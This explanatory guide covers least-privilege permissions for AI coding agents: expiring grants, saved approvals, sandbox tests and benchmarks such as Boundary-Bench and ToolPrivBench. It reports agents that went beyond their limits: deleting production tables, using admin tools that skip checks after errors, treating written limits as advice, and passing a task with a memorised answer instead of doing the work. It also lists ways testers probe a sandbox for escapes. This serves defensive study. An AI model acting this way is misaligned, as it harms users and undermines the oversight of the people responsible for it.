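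Usable(t) = (Initial ∪ Open grants at t) − Forbidden

In the paper's main example, an agent adds an optional time limit to an interface file, and the change also affects a second file that converts data for storage:

1. At the start, the agent can use the interface file, its tests and the test command.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
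3. The agent requests the second file. The contract lists this as a possible extension, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for this grant.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
6. The agent tries the old handle again. PORTICO refuses.

The agent can request only extensions that the contract already lists. It can't keep an extension open by writing that it needs more time, because PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started or a person's decision to revoke the extension. A token's expiry time is a cruder limit, because it ends access after a fixed period, such as an hour, whether the step took two minutes or is still unfinished.

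Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that opened the same grants at the same times but never closed them. Both completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reuse the access afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This result follows from the design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but does not measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access in practice.

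Closing access can keep agents from completing their tasks. On a set of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allow list that left everything open. With only the initial access and no extensions, the success rate was 21%. In further runs on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42, while the version that did not close access succeeded in all 42. Some grants closed too early, and some agents failed to request a new one. Closing a grant also does not erase what the model has already read.

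### How saved approvals widen a policy

A user who answers a prompt with "always allow" creates a grant that does not expire. In Claude Code, for example, a user who approves a test run can turn off future prompts for "npm test *". Anthropic explains that the software saves this rule in the repository's local settings and applies it to all later sessions there. Approval of a file edit, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

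Each saved rule widens the policy until someone deletes it. Suppose one of the shop's developers uses a coding agent on a laptop and saves three rules:

| Week | What the developer approved | Saved rule | What else the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running the front-end tests | npm test * | Anything that someone later adds to the test script |
| 3 | Listing recent commits | git * | Pushing to any branch or deleting one |
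| 6 | Running a short script that counts files | node * | Any JavaScript program |

The developer saw three harmless commands, but the agent can now do almost anything the developer's account can do. Broad rules like this are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that many of these rules covered whole programming languages. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

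A saved rule that covers a whole tool can be too loose. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search files for pricing data and chooses "Always Allow". The agent later uses the same tool to search the user's entire home folder, finds sensitive files and emails them with another already approved tool, all without a new prompt. The paper's alternative, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder, and asks again when a call goes outside that limit. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such calls. In a study with 16 users, participants saved these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as whole-tool permissions in the ordinary interface. ConLeash therefore reduces prompts partly by making people more willing to save an answer, which is safe only if the limits it offers are sensible.

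An approval for one exact command can later allow an action the user didn't approve. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that saved approvals in two agent products match the text of a command and ignore the files it uses. If a user approves a deployment command and someone then edits a configuration file that the command loads, the approval still holds, although the command now does something else. Cancelling the approval whenever any file changes would be safe but would end most approvals within hours.

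A saved approval should therefore expire at the earliest of these events:

1. The task that justified it ends.
2. Someone changes the script or configuration that defines what the approved command does.
3. Someone replaces the agent, its model or the tool that the rule names.
4. A fixed period passes, such as 30 days.

If people need the same approval again after it expires, the account's owner should decide whether to add a narrow version of it to the grant. Another click on a prompt should not be enough, because the person may be clicking out of fatigue. The test command still needs its sandbox, because the agent edits the tests on every run.

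### A test that needs a file from another repository

Suppose a developer at the shop writes a front-end test that compares the links on each page with routes.json, a file in the infrastructure repository that lists the site's public addresses. The test works on the developers' laptops, which have both repositories, but it fails on the agent's disposable machine because the file is missing.

The agent discovers this during a nightly run and requests the file. The harness denies the request because reading the infrastructure repository is not on the allow list and nobody is available to approve an exception. The harness records the request, and the agent reports the test as blocked and moves on to the next failure.

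In the morning, the account's owner considers whether the agent really needs the file and what the file would reveal. The agent could copy the file's contents into a pull request, so everyone who can read the front-end repository must be allowed to see them. The infrastructure team confirms that the file contains only public addresses. GitHub's permissions cover whole repositories, and read access to the one holding this file would also expose the company's server configuration, so the owner has to find a way to give the agent access to only the file.

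The solution is to give the file to the agent without giving it the repository. The owner adds a declared exception, modelled on a PORTICO contract:

```
exception: route-list
resource: infrastructure/config/routes.json
access: read one copy
opens: when the agent requests it for the link test
closes: when the full test suite passes, the run ends,
        or 60 minutes pass
remove this exception after: 30 days
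still forbidden: every other infrastructure file;
                 all payment code
```

The next run proceeds as follows:

1. The agent requests the file, and the harness matches the request to the exception.
2. The token broker fetches the file with a read-only key for the infrastructure repository. The agent never receives the key.
3. The harness places a read-only copy in the sandbox, and the agent repairs the test.
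4. The harness runs the full test suite. When it passes, the harness deletes the copy and records the closure.
5. If the agent requests the file again, the harness opens a new grant only for a new run of the link test.
6. The harness ends the session before the next repair, because the file's contents are still in the conversation.

The exception ends only after the full suite has run, because the suite repeats the link test, which fails without the file. The pipeline's test job also needs a copy of the file, which an earlier step can fetch with a key that the tests cannot access.

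If the missing file had been in the payments repository, the owner could not have approved the exception, because the company has ruled out reading payment code. A developer would have had to rewrite the test to use invented data.

After 30 days, the owner finds that the agent has used the exception on most nights. The infrastructure team starts publishing the address list as a package in the company's internal registry. The setup script now installs it with the other libraries, so the owner deletes the exception.

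## Testing whether the permissions are tight and the work still gets done

The shop has written its lists, placed its checks and closed its first exception, but nobody yet knows whether the whole arrangement works. A grant can be too loose, too tight or both at once. Ordinary repairs reveal only the missing permissions, so the company needs a procedure that tests for both faults:

1. List everything the agent can reach.
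2. Check that forbidden actions fail and permitted ones succeed.
3. Run representative tasks.
4. Sort the refusals into correct and mistaken ones.
5. Remove permissions that the work does not need.
6. Repeat the tests after every change.

### Checking what the agent can reach

The tester should start with the machine the agent runs on, not the policy files. Using the agent's account, the tester records which files the agent can read and write, which credentials it can find, what each credential permits, and which network addresses it can reach. Anything on this list that is not in the grant is access somebody overlooked, such as a cloud login left in a home folder.

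*The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes three developers whose coding agents ran without approval prompts on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables during debugging. These were scratch tables the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, so no data was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents. But the setup did not distinguish scratch tables from customer tables. Listing what the agents could reach would have revealed this danger before either deletion. Reviewing their actions would not have, because all of them were authorised.

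The tester then tries the forbidden actions with an ordinary script that runs under the agent's account and inside its sandbox. Asking the agent to try them is a poor test because the model may decline, which would make the limit seem to work even if it is missing.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) run such scripts before every trial of Boundary-Bench, a benchmark of how coding agents perform under security restrictions. Some scripts attempt each forbidden operation directly. Others try to get around the limits, for example by starting one shell inside another or connecting to an IP address instead of a domain name. The scripts also confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the software discards the machine and starts a new one.

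The shop already has tests for its repository settings. The disposable machine needs its own, with dummy files as targets so that a successful attempt does no harm:

| Limit | Direct attempt | Attempt to get around it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No files outside the project | Open a dummy file in another folder | Open it through a symbolic link in the project | Read a front-end test |
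| No changes to the agent's permissions | Add a rule to the settings file | Run a test that adds the rule | Write to the test cache |
| No outside connections | Contact an outside domain | Contact its numeric address from a test | Load a page from the machine's own web server |
| No cloud identity for commands | Request an identity statement from the shell | Request it from a test | The harness gets its token from the broker |

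### Running representative tasks

The shop can take its test tasks from its own history, for example 40 front-end tests that developers repaired last year. These should include awkward cases, such as a repair that deletes a file or needs a newer library. For each task, the shop restores the code from before the repair and lets the agent attempt the repair on a disposable machine. It should run every task several times, because the agent may take a different approach each time. It should also run the same tasks under a broader grant, on a machine with no real credentials. If a task fails under both grants, the permissions are probably not the cause.

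Replaying the developers' repairs first, without a model, shows which tasks the restrictions are likely to make harder for agents. Davidovich and colleagues did this with the published solutions to Boundary-Bench's 89 tasks. Under the strictest policy, 50 solutions still worked, and agents' success rate on those tasks fell only slightly, from 73.8% without restrictions to 71.8%. For another 32 tasks, the published solution no longer worked, but the researchers could write one that the policy allowed. Agents' success rate on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

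The tests should check that the agent did the work, not only that it gave the right answer. One Boundary-Bench task asks for a count of the tokens in a dataset that the strictest policy makes unreachable. In one trial, the download failed but the agent still passed by submitting the exact number, which it may have memorised during training. A test can also fail an agent that did the work. In a task to build the database program SQLite, every trial under the strictest policy failed at first. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the checker to also look in the folder named in the task, 80.6% of the trials passed.

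### Sorting the refusals

A refusal is mistaken if the agent's job required the action and no narrower action would have done. If the company banned the action on purpose, the refusal is correct even when the repair fails, because that repair is not part of the agent's job. Suppose the shop runs its 40 tasks three times each, and the logs show these refusals:

| Refused action | Runs affected, out of 120 | Could the repair succeed without it? | Decision |
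|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a new cache folder that the latest JavaScript runtime uses | 12 | No | Mistaken; add the folder |
| Download a newer library | 3 | No | Correct, unless the owner makes library updates part of the job |
| Look up an error message on a discussion site | 9 | Yes | Correct |
| Search for credentials in a home folder | 2 | Yes | Correct; find out what prompted the search |

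Mistaken refusals affected 12 of the 120 runs, or 10%. Counting individual refusals would be misleading, because agents retry. In Boundary-Bench, trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals, while trials that hit a limit on administrator rights averaged 1.4 refusals of that kind.

The tester should check the logs of the software that enforces the limits as well as the agent's own report, because the agent may see only a general error, such as the file system refusing writes, and may not know that a policy caused it.

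### Removing unused permissions

Accounts tend to accumulate permissions, as the figures from cloud customers show, so after the agent has worked for some weeks, the owner can check the log for permissions it was granted but hasn't used. A permission missing from the log may still be necessary.

Suppose the work needs a certain permission in a proportion p of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that none of 300 runs needs it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

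(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A permission that the agent did not use in 300 runs may still be needed in up to about 1% of runs. If the shop makes 1,000 repairs a year, removing the permission could block about ten of them. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs in which the agent never uses the permission.

Real runs are rarely independent. If the agent repaired the same 30 tests ten times each, the log provides little more evidence than 30 independent runs would, and the limit rises to almost 10%. A log from the spring also can't show which permissions the agent will need for the shop's Christmas pages.

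Whether to remove the permission depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At the shop, a missing permission leaves a test broken until someone reads the log the next morning, so 300 runs without using the permission are enough to justify removing it. For a permission that matters in an emergency, the company can remove it from the standing grant and write a temporary exception that the owner can activate.

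Logs can also make a permission look more necessary than it is, because agents sometimes use broad access when narrower access would do. To check, the owner can remove the permission on a test machine and rerun the representative tasks.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes regularly reviewing an agent's permissions. Software suggests removing standing permissions that the agent has not used during a set period, and making temporary ones standing if the agent has needed them in a large share of recent tasks. The owner decides each case, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that holding it all the time is safe.

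### Repeating the tests after changes

The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the harness, a tool, a credential or the test command, because the same limits can have different effects in different software. In Boundary-Bench, the strictest policy raised the cost of running the model Grok 4.5 by 98% in the Codex harness and by 167% in Grok Build.

A fix to the permissions also needs a new test. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* argues that a gap may remain even after one dangerous command disappears from the logs, because the agent might reach the same result with another command. For the deleted database tables, the team would have to confirm on all three developers' machines that the production database refuses such deletions or requires separate approval.

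### What strict limits cost in Boundary-Bench

Boundary-Bench, from August 2026, pairs 12 models with harnesses and runs them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each pair tried all 89 tasks three times at each of three policy levels. At the open level, the agent had full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. At the second level, it ran as an ordinary user. The strictest level also limited writes to a workspace and a few other folders, and network access to 205 listed domains.

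Under the strictest policy, every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the pair that lost least paid most:

| Model | Change in success, percentage points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

A company that chooses a model from results without restrictions may therefore choose the wrong one for its own systems.

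Seven tasks became impossible. Six required the agent to write to system folders that the policy made read-only, and the seventh was the token count. Without these seven, the losses shrink to between 2.4 and 13.5 points. The average results on the other 82 tasks show how the agents failed:

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
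| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. They looked for workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code, which took time and money. On two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues ran 100 times per condition with one model, the median cost roughly tripled. A company should therefore base its time and spending limits on tests run under its real permissions.

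Taking away administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on these 82 tasks. The step to the strictest level changed file, network and privilege limits together, so it is unclear which of them caused the remaining loss. The test-fixing agent does not need administrator rights, so it might lose less. In Boundary-Bench, the researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and listing them in the agent's instructions might prevent some of the wasted effort.

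The benchmark measures what restrictions cost, not how many attacks they stop. With only three trials per task, small differences between models mean little.

### Whether agents restrain themselves

Even tight permissions often leave the agent a choice of tools. If it picks a more powerful tool than the task needs, a mistake or a prompt injection can do more damage. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents pick a more powerful tool than they need.

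The benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. An agent fails the scenario if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a course. The usual enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent used an administrator's tool that skipped the normal checks.

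Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%. Errors made the agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and simulated tools fail in simpler ways than real ones.

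*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on their use of skills, which are reusable written instructions for a kind of task, including the task's limits. In the first part of the benchmark, the model gets 600 requests and must choose the narrowest suitable skill for each. In the second part, it gets 1,543 requests, each with an assigned skill, and must choose tools that stay within that skill.

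The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices, mostly by choosing something too broad. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, they failed 75.0% to 97.8% of the time. The full skill document was in the prompt for every tool choice, so Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice.

The tool results may overstate the problem. The benchmark compares each answer with one reference set of tools and counts any tool outside that set as excessive. But a task can have more than one minimal set of tools, so some answers marked excessive may have been reasonable alternatives.

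### Instructions and privilege labels

Models may choose tools more carefully if they know how much authority each one carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by labelling the tools in all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. Each label gives the type of access and a cost out of ten, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In other runs, they instead told the model to use the minimum permissions and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a more powerful one. They also tested the labels and the instruction together.

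The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show how the two methods differ:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model usually tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The labels halved the benchmark's official failure rate but hardly increased the number of tasks the model completed safely. With both, it more often retried an ordinary tool, which was enough to complete the task.

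Labels reduced early use of powerful tools on every model but Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the eight tested, which used them early in only 1.5% of scenarios without labels. Labels and the instruction together raised safe completion on seven models, though the instruction alone worked better for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the small model Llama-3.1-8B, labels reduced the share of tasks completed from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because the model more often called tools that did not exist.

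The improvement came from the content of the labels, not just the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with each tool's typical response time, no model became more restrained, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. In a smaller test with two Qwen models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random. Models may therefore also follow false labels, so a company should write its own rather than accept those supplied with outside tools.

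### Training for restraint

Developers can also train a model to prefer narrower tools. Yang and colleagues showed three small Qwen models examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with ordinary tools and penalise turning to powerful ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's failure rate on ToolPrivBench fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the lowest rate among the three models was 18.9%. All three stayed within about 4% of their original scores on general tests.

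General safety training did not have the same effect. It trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing the narrowest tool for a legitimate one. The model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks that involved real commands and MCP tools. They scored each run on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, contacting outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, they calculated

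Excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

and reduced the reward when there was any excess. After 1,500 training tasks, the model completed 98.5% of test runs safely, up from 64.4%, and it did well even on types of task that were absent from training.

This restraint did not carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the failure rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%, or to 26.7% with an added instruction to use the least privilege. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe completion on a smaller set of tasks, and Tu and Tu used the best one.

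### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, by three of the researchers who tested the labels, proposes to combine visible costs with enforced limits. The agent starts with a small set of standing permissions and can rent others within limits set by its owner. A credential issuer outside the model charges the rent to a budget that refills over time:

Cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w), taken over every rented permission

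The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s is 1.5 when the session has one of the following and 3 when it has two: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

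Suppose a coding agent can read public bug reports, which are untrusted text. Renting read access to the code in its public repository uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units of its budget a minute. Renting write access as well adds a way to send data out, so the two together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that rents both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. If it rents read access for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then gives both up, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. The issuer withdraws everything the agent has rented when the budget runs out.

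These figures come from a simulation with illustrative settings, and the proposal includes no trial with real agents. The label experiment supports the part of the idea that visible costs can change a model's choices, but it did not test a budget.

### Why enforced limits are still needed

The model's own restraint is useful where enforced limits cannot be tightened further. For example, telling the test-fixing agent to change as few files as possible may keep it from rewriting 200 tests to repair one.

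A model's restraint makes misuse less likely but doesn't prevent it. With both labels and the instruction, Kimi K2.5 still used a powerful tool in 57.0% of the ToolPrivBench scenarios. Removing those tools would have cut the figure to zero, and the ordinary tools would still have been enough to complete every task.

These experiments also did not include an attacker trying to persuade the agent to use a powerful tool. Such an attack might lead the model to use a tool it would otherwise avoid, but it would not change what the agent's credential allows.

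Strict limits may even make agents more likely to use powerful tools, because the limits cause more errors, and agents in ToolPrivBench turned to powerful tools after errors. The benchmark used temporary faults, so it does not show whether permission refusals have the same effect. Still, a company that blocks a narrow action should check that the agent cannot get the same result through a broader one.

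### Measures a reviewer should ask for

Agent-security benchmarks usually report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. *Ajar* (2026) adds a measure of the excess access that a defence leaves open, even if no attack in the test uses it. It tries calls that a task needs and calls that it does not, then calculates two figures:

Sufficiency = needed calls allowed ÷ needed calls tested

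Leakage = harm of the excess calls allowed ÷ harm of all the excess calls tested

Suppose the shop tests 40 needed calls and its limits allow 38, so sufficiency is 0.95. It also tests four excess calls and weights each by its potential harm: 10 for reading payment code, 10 for deploying, 8 for changing infrastructure and 2 for overwriting a branch from an earlier repair. If only the overwrite succeeds, leakage is 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.07. A grant that refused every call would have zero leakage but also zero sufficiency, so a reviewer needs both figures.

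*Ajar* reports results for five defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed. Leakage also varied between runs on identical input, so a reviewer should ask for repeated tests and the range of results.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint left open | Leakage, with a list of the excess actions that succeeded | The limits may also block necessary work |
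| Needed actions allowed | Sufficiency | The grant may allow far more than the work needs |
| Mistaken refusals | Share of runs in which a refusal blocked a needed action | The test tasks may be too easy |
| Task success | Difference between the proposed grant and a broader one on the same tasks | The checker may accept work the agent did not do |
| Cost and time | The same comparison, per completed task | The agent may finish only the easy tasks |
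| Successful attacks | Share of planted instructions that lead to a forbidden action | Attackers may find methods the test did not include |
| Avoidable use of powerful tools | Share of runs in which a narrower tool would have done | The agent may simply have stopped working |
| Unused permissions | Each unused permission, with the number of independent runs observed | The work may still need the permission on rare occasions |
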